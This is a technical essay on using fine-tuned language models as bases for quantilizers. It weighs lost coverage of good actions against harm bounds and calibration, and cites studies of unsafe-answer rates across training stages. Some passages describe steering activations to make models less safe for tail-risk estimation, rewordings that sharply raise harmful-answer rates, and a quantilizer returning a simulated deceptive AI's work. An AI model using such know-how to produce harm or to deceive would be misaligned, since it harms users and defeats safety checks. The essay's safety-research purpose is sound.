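The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. Conditioning by discarding samples that score too low keeps each action's probability at or below 1/q times its base probability. If we instead condition by telling the model in the prompt that the response scored in the top tenth, the output depends on how well the model has learned which responses score highly, and this bound is not guaranteed.

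An operator who reweights samples does need likelihoods. Suppose the operator draws 1,000 repairs from the pretrained model and weights each by its probability under the SFT checkpoint divided by its probability under the pretrained model. About 20 draws are redesigns, each with a weight of 0.05, so the estimated redesign rate for the SFT checkpoint is 0.1%. Sampling that checkpoint directly would take about 20,000 draws to reach the same precision. The method uses each likelihood only as the probability that the model produces that output, so it doesn't require calibration of any kind. But the likelihoods must describe the sampler in use, including its temperature and truncation. The estimate also becomes unreliable when the weights vary widely between wordings, as they often do in long responses.

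Searching for high-scoring actions, instead of waiting for them to appear in samples, also requires likelihoods. A search that returns the best action it finds is a maximizer. To keep the harm bound, the search must return each action a with probability at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the total probability of all wordings of the action under the base distribution. Using the likelihood of a single wording keeps the bound but makes this limit far too strict.

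Asking the model how often it would take a rare action is easier, but the answer is generated text, and the experiments on sampling fidelity show that it can differ greatly from the model's likelihoods.

### Carrying a harm bound over from people

Likelihoods matter most in the safety argument. Carey's assumption about hidden harm concerns demonstrations, and in MIRI's account the base can be a person's own probabilities, but the quantilizer here samples from a model. Evidence that people rarely cause damage applies to the model only if the model doesn't take harmful actions much more often than they do.

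Write P(a) for the probability that a trusted person takes action a, D(a) for the model's probability, and R for the largest value of D(a)/P(a) over all actions. Then D(a) ≤ R·P(a) for every action. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, and so at most (R/q)·P(a). Averaging the harm as in the proof of the 1/q bound gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (R/q)·Σ P(a)h(a),

so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most R/q times the people's.

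Suppose people use a method for 5% of tasks and a narrowed model uses it for 90%. If no other action has a higher ratio, R is 18. The model's expected harm can then be up to 18 times the people's, and a 0.1-quantilizer's can be up to 180 times. The quantilizer can make the method itself at most 20 times as common, since that is already 100% of tasks, but it can make rarer variants of the method 180 times as common. For example, if one use of the method in 100 does damage, those uses make up 0.05% of the people's actions and 0.9% of the model's. If they also have the highest proxy utility, a 0.1-quantilizer returns them 9% of the time, which is 180 times as often as people do.

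Narrowing can therefore weaken the safety argument as well as reduce usefulness. *Embedded Agency* compares a safe base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe. A narrowed model picks the same apple nine times out of ten. If that apple is good, the model is safer than the people it imitates, but an operator who cannot tell whether it is good has to allow for the 18-fold increase. In the repair example, the SFT checkpoint's narrowing weakens the safety argument very little, because the checkpoint patches 99% of programs and the demonstrators patch 94%, a ratio of 1.05.

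An operator does not need R if they can measure harm in the model's own samples, which is possible when an inspector can see the damage. When harm is hidden or delayed, people's track record may be the only evidence available.

R is infinite if the model gives any probability to an action that people never take, and without truncation a softmax always does. The argument can still work with a finite R if the operator puts every action with a higher ratio into a separate set, B, and knows a maximum harm, h_max, for any action. Then

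quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (R × people's expected harm + D(B) × h_max)/q,

where D(B) is the model's total probability for actions in B.

A small average difference between the model and people can't replace a small R. If their total variation distance is v, the quantilizer's expected harm can exceed 1/q times people's expected harm by as much as v·h_max/q. In Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments, the closest match after fine-tuning had a median distance of 0.06. With q = 0.1 and harm on a scale from 0 to 1, the extra expected harm at that distance could be as high as 0.6.

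Ordinary training also does little to keep R small for rare actions. If people take a harmful action 0.001% of the time and the model takes it 18 times as often (0.018%), the model's average cross-entropy loss is only 0.00014 higher than a perfect copy's.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that avoids this problem. It keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and, at each step, considers only those with substantial weight given the evidence so far. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. As long as the true demonstrator is among the models considered, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. When the demonstrator's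 choices are also counted, no action is more than twice as likely at any step as it would be if the demonstrator were acting alone, and this factor approaches 1 as the requests become rare.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, although their upper bound shrinks slowly as the event becomes rarer. In a simulation with about half a million candidate models, the imitator took over from a travel agent whose clients leave if they receive the wrong mix of restaurant recommendations. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The guarantee requires the candidates to include the true demonstrator, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic. SFT also lacks the imitator's cautious estimates and requests for help.

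### Confidence and accuracy after fine-tuning

Most published evidence concerns confidence calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pretrained models with their released instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The pretrained models had calibration errors between 0.02 and 0.07, and the instruction-tuned versions between 0.33 and 0.66. For Gemma-3-12B, the error rose from 0.02 to 0.53 while accuracy fell slightly, from 42.4% to 39.8%. The increase came from higher confidence, which on another set of hard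 questions rose from an average of around 40% to over 90%. The instruction-tuned models had been through every stage of post-training, so the results do not show how much of the increase SFT caused.

The chat template accounts for a small part of the increase in calibration error. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pretrained models on the MMLU questions, then their instruction-tuned versions with and without the template. Instruction tuning raised the calibration error by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template added 2.7. The effect of instruction tuning varied widely between models. Without the template, it was 2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 32 points for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Here, too, instruction tuning means full post-training.

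The same researchers showed each instruction-tuned model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the model's own turn or the user's, and measured its confidence in the answer. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn, depending on how they measured it. A similar bias is likely when an operator asks a model to assess an action it has just proposed.

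Two sets of experiments isolate the effect of SFT. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025) measured confidence by sampling, so their results are more relevant to a quantilizer than tests of multiple-choice probabilities. For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning step by step. Within one family of 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, the pretrained model and the SFT checkpoint were both better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences.

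They offer an explanation based on the cross-entropy loss used in both pretraining and SFT. If a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss on them by about 0.02. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would lower its loss, and argue that training tends to find these easy improvements.

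The explanation applies only to questions like those in the training data, and it assumes that training stopped before loss on new examples began to rise, as it can in SFT with too many passes. The model must also be able to predict its own mix of answers before it begins to write. With step-by-step reasoning on grade-school math, pretrained models were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right even when it made up a modest share of the samples. The measure also uses only the most common answer, whereas coverage of rare good actions depends on the others.

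### Label smoothing

The other experiments on SFT test label smoothing. With a smoothing rate of β = 0.1, the training target gives the demonstrated token 90% of the probability instead of 100% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary, which discourages extreme confidence.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing, and tested each on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Smoothing changed accuracy by about one point at most and lowered calibration error in all 27 comparisons. Calibration error fell most for Gemma2-2B on MMLU, from 0.353 to 0.016. In other tests, smoothing helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models less than the 8-billion one. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty a small model with a large vocabulary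 has in concentrating its probability, which leaves less overconfidence to correct.

That comparison does not include the models before fine-tuning. A follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used two benchmarks, covering 29 and 42 languages, to test similar models before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the calibration errors after fine-tuning on one instruction dataset, OpenHermes.

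| Model and benchmark | Pretrained | SFT | SFT with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.087 |
| Gemma2-2B, GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B, GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

SFT alone usually made calibration worse, but only Gemma2-2B deteriorated severely, and Mistral-7B improved slightly on one benchmark. Fine-tuning on another dataset, Tulu3Mixture, changed calibration in the same directions. For the two larger models, the increases in calibration error were far smaller than those Hu and colleagues found after full post-training. The studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is rough, but together with the Mistral results it suggests that much of the overconfidence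 in released chat models comes from the stages after SFT.

Label smoothing could still make a model a worse base for a quantilizer. Its target gives every token except the demonstrated one the same probability, so it makes good and harmful alternatives alike more likely. A model that matched a smoothed target exactly would choose a token at random from the vocabulary in a tenth of its steps, and only about one in 38,000 of its 100-token responses would contain no random choices. Real models don't fit the target this closely, and truncation removes many of the random tokens, but smoothing still pushes the model away from human behaviour. Benchmarks that compare only the listed answers cannot detect this effect. An operator who adopts a smoothed model therefore has to sample complete actions from it and estimate their harm again.

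### Sampling from a stated distribution

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models follow a target distribution given in the prompt. They called each model 200 times per target and measured the total variation distance between the distribution of its answers and the target. The five targets included a fair coin, a 70–30 choice and an even choice among five options.

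| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Each distance is an average over the five targets. This average rose after tuning in every family, although the Llama model improved on the 70–30 choice. The pretrained models were also poor samplers.

For OLMo-2, whose developers released the checkpoint from each stage, the distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The increase from 0.236 to 0.321 isolates the effect of SFT and is the second largest of the three. Additional training by itself does not seem to cause the increase, since a Qwen2.5 model that had continued pretraining on trillions of tokens, without instructions, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203.

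Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, to describe the distribution instead of sampling from it. For a 70–30 choice, it described the proportions correctly, but when sampling it returned the more likely option in all 200 calls. Describing the target was easy because the prompt had already stated it. The result still shows why an operator can't use a model's description of its behaviour to estimate the probability of a rare action, since the model may give a 30% chance for an action it never takes.

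SFT can improve sampling fidelity if the examples are varied. Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models, most of them already instruction-tuned, on requests for random numbers from 24 families of distributions. One of their two methods was ordinary cross-entropy training on answers drawn from the correct distribution and redrawn each time a prompt recurred. They then drew 1,000 numbers for each of 36 prompts from 12 other families. Both methods reduced the typical distance from the target distribution by a factor of two to four. The effect extended to open requests such as naming a random city, where the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability grew 10- to 100-fold. Arithmetic reasoning got worse in some models.

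These results fit the explanation that demonstrations with one answer per prompt cause much of the narrowing. But a quantilizer's base has to produce useful and harmless actions at suitable rates when the prompt specifies no distribution, which is different from sampling randomly on request. A model could sample cities evenly when asked and still leave out redesigns.

### Matching people's answers

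Surveys come closer to measuring how well a model matches people, and their results conflict. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 people and had it answer 100 opinion questions as each of them. The average distance from the real distribution of answers was 0.46. In a smaller test that repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. When GPT-4o was asked directly for the population's distribution, the distance fell to 0.22. There was no pretrained version of GPT-4o for comparison, so the results show that its answers were narrow but not why.

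By contrast, Hu and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised a model's score from 7.7 to 18.2 on SimBench, which tests how well models predict the distribution of human responses. Skobelev and colleagues brought instruction-tuned models closer to human responses by fine-tuning them on real survey answers. Overconfidence about exam questions is therefore not evidence that a model predicts people poorly, and each candidate model has to be measured separately.

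Even these studies measure only part of what the inherited harm bound requires. They compare common answers to survey questions, where no answer is harmful, and report average distances. But R depends on the action with the worst ratio, and that action may be rare.

### A test for a candidate base

An operator who wants to rely on people's safety record can estimate R directly:

1. Choose tasks that many trusted people have done independently, and exclude their responses from the training data.
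2. Draw many complete actions from the model on each task, in separate calls, with the sampler, template and range of prompt wordings that the quantilizer will use.
3. For a few short actions, compare the computed likelihood with the frequency in the samples. A mismatch usually means that the likelihood ignores truncation, temperature or the template.
4. Group actions with the same effect and the same potential for harm. Use half of the data to find the groups that the model produces too often, and the other half to estimate their ratios.
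5. For each group, divide the upper confidence limit on the model's share by the lower limit on the people's share. Take the largest result as R, and assign groups with too few human examples to B.
6. Put R, D(B) and q into the formula for the inherited bound and compare the result with the harm limit.

The wording of prompts matters because a narrowed model can give different answers to different phrasings of the same question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that sampling across paraphrases improved confidence calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas changing the temperature improved calibration but reduced accuracy. If the quantilizer will draw from several paraphrases, its base distribution is the average of the model's output distributions under them, so the test has to use the same mixture.

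The operator also needs repeated responses to each task, because pooling all programs can hide differences between the model and people. Suppose people redesign any given program 6% of the time, while the model always redesigns the same 6% of programs. The pooled rates match, but on the programs the model redesigns, it is about 17 times as likely as people to do so.

If a method appears in 50 of 1,000 human responses and 900 of 1,000 model responses, the estimated ratio is 18, but the 95% intervals are consistent with a ratio as high as 24. If it appears in 5 of only 100 human responses, that upper limit rises to 43. Actions without human precedent are harder to rule out. Even if none of the model's 1,000 responses falls in B, D(B) could be as high as 0.3%, which adds 0.03 to the harm bound when q = 0.1 and the maximum harm is 1. Reducing that addition to 0.001 would take 30,000 responses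 with none in B.

Suppose the people's expected harm is 0.0001, R is 24 and D(B) is at most 0.3%. The inherited bound at q = 0.1 is then 0.054. To meet a harm limit of 0.01, the operator would have to raise q to 0.54, which leaves the quantilizer little room to optimize. The operator could instead measure harm in the model's own outputs and apply the 1/q bound to that figure.

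## Weighing lost utility against reduced harm

Under a fixed harm limit, a less harmful base permits a smaller q, which makes rare good actions more likely. Fine-tuning can therefore make the redesign rarer in the base but more common in the quantilizer's output. This happens when fine-tuning reduces the base's expected harm by a larger factor than it reduces the redesign's probability in the base.

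### The break-even rule

Write C for the base's expected harm and e for the harm limit. A quantilizer's expected harm is at most C/q, so the operator can be sure of meeting the limit only if C/q is no larger than e. The smallest q that passes this test is

q = C/e.

If C is larger than e, this value exceeds 1 and no quantilizer on that base passes. Otherwise, substituting it for q in the earlier formula min(1, g/q) gives the chance of returning a good action when good actions rank first:

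min(1, g·e/C).

The harm limit is the same for both bases. Until one of the chances reaches 1, the better base is therefore the one with the larger g/C, the probability of good actions per unit of expected harm. The SFT checkpoint wins if

(pretrained C)/(SFT C) > (pretrained g)/(SFT g),

which means that fine-tuning reduced harm by a larger factor than it reduced the probability of good actions. In the repair example, harm fell 100-fold and the redesign became 20 times rarer, so the SFT checkpoint offers five times the chance of a redesign.

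This advantage disappears when the limit is loose. The SFT checkpoint reaches the cap at e = 1%, where redesigns fill almost its whole top fraction, and the pretrained model reaches it at e = 5%. With a limit of 5% or more, either base can supply a redesign nearly every time. The pretrained model needs about 50 draws, compared with about 1,000 for the SFT checkpoint, but its expected harm is five times as high.

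A tight limit favours the SFT checkpoint even more than the rule suggests, because the pretrained model cannot meet the limit at any q when e is below 0.1%. Limits this tight are realistic for an agent that works often. If the operator accepts an average of one deletion in 1,000 repairs, the pretrained model has to run at q = 1, which is plain sampling, and achieves a true value of 1.68. The SFT checkpoint can run at q = 0.01 and achieves 5.40. At one deletion in 10,000 repairs, only the SFT checkpoint meets the limit, with q = 0.1 and a value of 5.04.

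### The repair example at a 1% harm limit

The next table compares the two bases when the operator accepts an expected harm of 0.01, or one deletion per hundred repairs. Each of the last three rows changes one probability in the SFT checkpoint and adjusts the patch's probability by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Base | q | Redesign | Patch | Shortcut | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
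| Pretrained model | 0.1 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 5.75 |
| SFT checkpoint | 0.001 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 8.91 |
| SFT checkpoint, with q restricted by cost | 0.01 | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 5.40 |
| SFT checkpoint, redesign at 0.001% | 0.001 | 1% | 98% | 1% | 4.99 |
| SFT checkpoint, redesign at 0.02% | 0.001 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 5.75 |
| SFT checkpoint, shortcut at 0.01% | 0.01 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 5.35 |

The first two rows show why lost coverage alone is a bad reason to reject a base. Fine-tuning made the redesign 20 times rarer, but the quantilizer now returns it 99% of the time, up from 20%. It returns the shortcut the other 1% of the time because the shortcut ranks above the redesign.

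That result requires a lot of sampling, since a q of 0.001 calls for at least 1,000 draws per repair. Best-of-1,000 achieves a value of only 7.45 because its draws often contain no redesign. Drawing 10,000 repairs and returning a random one of the best ten raises the value to about 8.4. By comparison, best-of-10 on the pretrained model achieves 5.57.

If the operator is limited to q = 0.01, the SFT checkpoint's value is slightly below the pretrained model's, but its expected harm is a tenth as large. The pretrained model yields 0.35 more units of value per repair and causes nine more deletions per 1,000 repairs. It is the better choice only if the harm from a deletion is less than about 39 units, the value of eight patches.

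In the fourth row, the redesign is 2,000 times rarer than under the pretrained model, and a 100-fold reduction in harm cannot make up for this. Quantilizing such a base is nearly pointless. A single sample from the base has a value of 4.95 and an expected harm of 0.001%, and quantilizing adds only 0.04 to the value while increasing the harm a thousandfold.

At 0.02%, the redesign and the shortcut are both 100 times rarer and the quantilizer's output is identical to the pretrained model's, so this is the break-even point. The rule agrees with the true value here because patches fill the rest of the output in both cases. With a limit of 0.2%, the pretrained model would need q = 0.5 and would return a useless reply more than a third of the time. The chance of a redesign does not reflect these useless replies, so an operator should compare the average value of the whole output where possible.

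### Worst-case harm and actual harm

C/q is an upper bound on a quantilizer's harm, and the actual harm reaches it only if the harmful actions rank near the top. In the example, the shortcut ranks first, so the actual harm equals C/q. In other cases, it can be far lower.

Suppose that the pretrained model's expected harm is still 0.1%, but only 0.001% comes from shortcuts and the other 0.099% comes from abusive replies that repair nothing. Fine-tuning removes the abuse and leaves the shortcuts as common as before. The rule again allows q = 0.1 on the pretrained model and q = 0.001 on the SFT checkpoint. But the 0.1-quantilizer would never return the abusive replies, because they score too low, so its actual expected harm is 0.01%. The quantilizer on the SFT checkpoint has an expected harm of 1%, which is within the limit but a hundred times higher, even though the checkpoint itself is far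 less harmful than the pretrained model.

An operator who can recognize the abusive replies can avoid this distortion by discarding them from both bases before estimating C. Discarding 0.099% of the output raises the probability of everything else by only about 0.1%. The pretrained model could then also run at q = 0.001 and return the redesign about 99% of the time, without fine-tuning.

If nobody can recognize a harm, the operator cannot know how it ranks and needs the ceiling. Fine-tuning deserves credit under the rule for reducing this kind of harm, but a drop in visible abuse is weak evidence that it has done so.

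### Errors in the estimate of harm

If the operator overestimates C by a factor of ten, the chance of a good action can fall by a factor of ten, while underestimating C by the same factor can raise the quantilizer's expected harm to ten times the limit.

The last row of the table gives the correct choice of q when the SFT checkpoint produces the shortcut 0.01% of the time. An operator who mistakenly believed the figure was 0.001% would set q to 0.001. The quantilizer would then return the redesign in 90% of repairs and delete data in the other 10%. Its true value, excluding the harm, would be 8.1, so users who judged it by its successful repairs might be satisfied. At the correct q of 0.01, the value is 5.35, and the pretrained model is the better base.

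The SFT checkpoint is better only if its expected harm is below 0.005%. Showing this by sampling takes 60,000 draws without a shortcut, and even if the true rate is 0.001%, the chance of seeing none in 60,000 is only 55%. In general, if no harmful action appears in n draws and no action has a harm above H, the 95% upper limit on C is about 3H/n. To justify a given q, the operator therefore needs

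n = 3H/(q·e)

draws with no harm among them. For q = 0.001, e = 0.01 and H = 1, that is 300,000 draws.

A fine-tuned base can be a hundred times less harmful, but the operator can use only as much of that reduction as the tests confirm, so the amount of testing can decide which base looks better. With 30,000 draws from each, the pretrained model produces about 30 shortcuts. This puts the upper limit on its harm at 0.14%, which allows a q with a value of 5.55. The SFT checkpoint most likely produces none, which gives an upper limit of 0.01%, a q of 0.01 and a value of 5.40, so the operator would choose the pretrained model. With 300,000 draws, the SFT checkpoint typically produces three shortcuts, and its upper limit drops to 0.0026%. Its value rises to 6.5, while the pretrained model's rises only to 5.7.

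### Harm rates by training stage

Developers' reports help little in finding C for matched models. The safety tables in *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) compare SFT checkpoints with later stages and with other companies' instruction-tuned models, but not with the pretrained models those checkpoints came from.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, provide the missing comparison for the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues tested for diversity. They gave each checkpoint 436 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set and 1,200 from AILuminate, and generated one answer to each by choosing the most probable token at every step. A language model judged whether each answer gave real help with the harmful request. The last column shows SORRY-Bench results from that test set's own judging model.

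| Olmo 3 checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after preference training | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

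According to the first judge, SFT reduced unsafe answers by a factor of 7 to 13 in the Instruct line and 3 to 4 in the Think line. According to SORRY-Bench's own judge, the factors were only 3.9 and 1.6. If expected harm fell by any of these factors, a good action that had become 20 times rarer would fail the break-even test. Common correct answers would usually pass, since pass@16 rose or changed little on most tasks in the diversity study.

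The table also gives an operator reason to prefer the Instruct SFT checkpoint to the finished chat model. It had the lowest unsafe rate on both sets of requests among the 12 Olmo 3 checkpoints tested, and later training made the Instruct line less varied.

Some of these differences are uncertain. The 3.0% represents 13 unsafe answers, with a 95% interval from about 1.8% to 5%. When Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint again at the same settings, the rates were 3.9% and 5.4%, and only 63% and 55% of the answers were identical to the first run's. Part of the difference may also come from the format, because the pretrained model received its requests as plain text to continue, while the others used a chat template.

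These rates are poor substitutes for C even if they are accurate. They measure how a model responds to harmful requests, whereas the repair agent receives a legitimate request and may do damage in carrying it out. Learning to refuse requests for scam instructions may not make a model less likely to delete the data on which a program fails. The rates also count a mild insult and working malware equally, while C depends on severity. Refusals can also reduce g if they spread to legitimate tasks. *Tulu 3* tests for this with 210 harmless queries designed to resemble harmful ones.

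A low rate may also reflect incompetence. At a temperature of 1.6, the Instruct SFT checkpoint's rate fell to zero under SORRY-Bench's own judge because its output had degenerated. At temperatures up to 1, the first judge's rates on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1%. This is mildly reassuring for an operator who wants to sample at temperature 1 to preserve rare actions.

### Rare harms and reworded requests

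Sampling one answer per request will usually miss rare harmful answers, which a quantilizer can make much more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models 313 harmful questions and sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1.

| Model | Harmful most-probable answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
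|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of questions | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

C requires the average probability of a harmful answer, which neither column gives. For Olmo-3-7B, the 17.9% represents 56 questions. If each of them produced one harmful answer in 10,000, the average over all questions would be about 0.002%, well below the 0.3% in the first column. If half the answers to those 56 questions were harmful, the average would be about 9%.

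Angell and colleagues estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples by making the model less safe. They calculate the average difference between its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to its activations while it writes, which makes harmful answers more common. They may also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They then reweight the harmful answers by likelihood, as in the earlier estimate of the SFT checkpoint's redesign rate, to estimate the original model's rate of harm. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%.

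The same technique could make the 300,000 draws for the SFT checkpoint more practical, but only for harm that a judge detects and the altered model produces. If the altered model rarely deletes data, a small sample can miss the shortcut and give an estimate that is far too low.

The wording of the request can matter more than the choice of base. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. An operator who estimates C on a tidy set of test prompts could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude about the requests users send. A sample of real requests gives a better estimate of the average. If the harm limit has to hold for every request, not just on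 average, the operator must set q using the highest C among the requests.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an exact method that searches the tree of possible continuations of a prompt and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the model's probability of harm. If this bound is above e, an operator can reject the base because even plain sampling breaks the limit, but approving a base requires an upper bound.

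### Does quantilizing a language model gain enough?

Choosing between the two bases assumes that quantilizing either one is worthwhile, which Adam Jermyn disputes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more powerful. As q shrinks, the quantilizer becomes more likely to return the work of an unusually capable simulated person, whose inventions may have terrible side effects, or of a simulated deceptive AI posing as a person. The gain is also small for the number of samples required. Choosing from the top fraction q provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection and takes about 1/q samples, so ten bits require roughly a thousand samples. Jermyn thinks developers would do better to train a larger model for longer.

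The repair example supports part of this argument, because improving the base gave a better tradeoff between value and harm than quantilizing the pretrained model. Quantilizing with ten draws per repair raises the pretrained model's value from 1.68 to 5.75, at an expected harm of 1%. Sampling once from the SFT checkpoint gives a value of 4.96, or 86% as much, with a thousandth of the harm.

Further selection is still the only way to get redesigns regularly from the SFT checkpoint. The number of bits is a poor guide to the benefit of that selection, which depends on how much better the rare actions are than the common ones. A redesign with a probability of 0.1% takes ten bits, or about a thousand draws, to reach, and those draws would be wasted if it were only slightly better than a patch. Coverage loss strengthens Jermyn's case, because every halving of a good action's probability adds one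 bit and doubles the number of draws needed.

Power and danger both rise as q falls, but how much each rises depends on the base. As long as patches make up the rest of the output, lowering q replaces them with redesigns and shortcuts in the proportions in which the base produces them. The SFT checkpoint produces 100 redesigns for every shortcut. Each redesign gains 4 units of value, and each shortcut loses 5 units plus the harm from the deletion. Lowering q is therefore worthwhile as long as a deletion does less than 395 units of harm, or the value of about 80 patches. The pretrained model produces only 20 redesigns per shortcut, so its threshold is 75 units, or 15 patches.

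Experiments provide little evidence against Jermyn's claim, since Carey's quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one of his three control tasks, and only at the smallest q.

One reply to the post objects that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that are not generative models, when the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. Quantilizers do well by that standard, both in the repair example and in Carey's experiments. But an operator who already has an SFT checkpoint can sample from it directly, so Jermyn's comparison is more relevant for choosing q.

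The same commenter considers the trade-off between filtering and safety less important than the danger that the training distribution was never safe. In the break-even rule, this danger corresponds to underestimating C, and the table shows that a tenfold underestimate is enough to reverse the choice of base. The commenter also suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid the extra sampling. This would require fewer draws, but a model that faithfully reproduced the quantilizer's behavior would also cause the same harm.

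Another reply points out that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist. The theorem requires only that the base's average harm be finite, but an operator who estimates that average from samples also needs a maximum. After 300,000 harmless draws, the base may still contain a harmful action with a probability of one in 100,000. If that action's harm is 1,000, it adds 0.01 to C, which uses up a 1% limit before any quantilizing.

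A third commenter proposes raising the model's performance gradually by repeatedly asking for results in the top 5% of those seen so far and adding its outputs to its training data. Jermyn replies that a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model. The harm bound supports his concern, because if each round reproduced the top 5% of the previous round, five rounds could make an action 3.2 million times as likely as it was at the start.

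RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, raises a related problem about prompts. A language model that continues a prompt already resembles a quantilizer on human text, with q equal to the probability that a person would write that prompt. This probability is tiny for any detailed prompt, so even if human writing is harmless on average, that guarantees almost nothing about the continuation. An operator can avoid the problem by estimating C from responses to the actual prompts. Then only the quantilizer's own q weakens the bound.

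### When to use neither base

If C exceeds e for both bases, even a single sample from either base breaks the limit. For example, a 1% limit would rule out a base at every q if its expected harm were 3%, which is the lowest unsafe rate in the Olmo 3 table.

The answer is the same when the operator has no credible upper limit on C. This can happen when the harm is hidden or delayed and the model differs too much from people for their safety record to apply to it. It can also happen when the worst action is so severe that testing is impractical. For example, with H = 1,000 and a 1% limit, the operator needs 300,000 harmless draws to justify plain sampling and 300 million to justify q = 0.001.

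A base may also meet the harm limit but be too weak for the task. To return a good action with probability s, the quantilizer needs a base whose g is at least s·C/e. If an operator wants a redesign half the time at a 1% harm limit, the pretrained model needs a g of 5% but has only 2%. The SFT checkpoint needs 0.05% and has 0.1%, so it qualifies if its expected harm really is 0.001%. But if the operator knows from 300,000 test draws only that this harm is below 0.0026%, the checkpoint needs a g of 0.13%, and neither base qualifies.

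The operator can also do nothing, which has a value of zero in the repair example. For every shortcut, the pretrained model produces patches and redesigns worth 1,680 units. If a deletion does more harm than that, no choice of q can guarantee a better result than leaving the program broken. The SFT checkpoint's threshold is about 496,000 units, so it is worth using over a wide range of harms where the pretrained model is not. Over most of that range, the operator should sample from it without quantilizing, because lowering q helps only if a deletion does less than 395 units of harm.

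## Restoring lost actions without losing the harm bound

Under the break-even rule, changing the base to restore lost actions helps at a fixed harm limit only if the change raises the probability of good actions, g, by a larger factor than it raises the base's expected harm, C. The rule doesn't apply when the operator can't draw enough samples to use a small q. In the repair example, a quantilizer that draws from the SFT checkpoint and can't go below q = 0.01 has an expected harm of 0.1%. If the limit is 1%, the operator can switch to a base that is somewhat more harmful but produces more redesigns.

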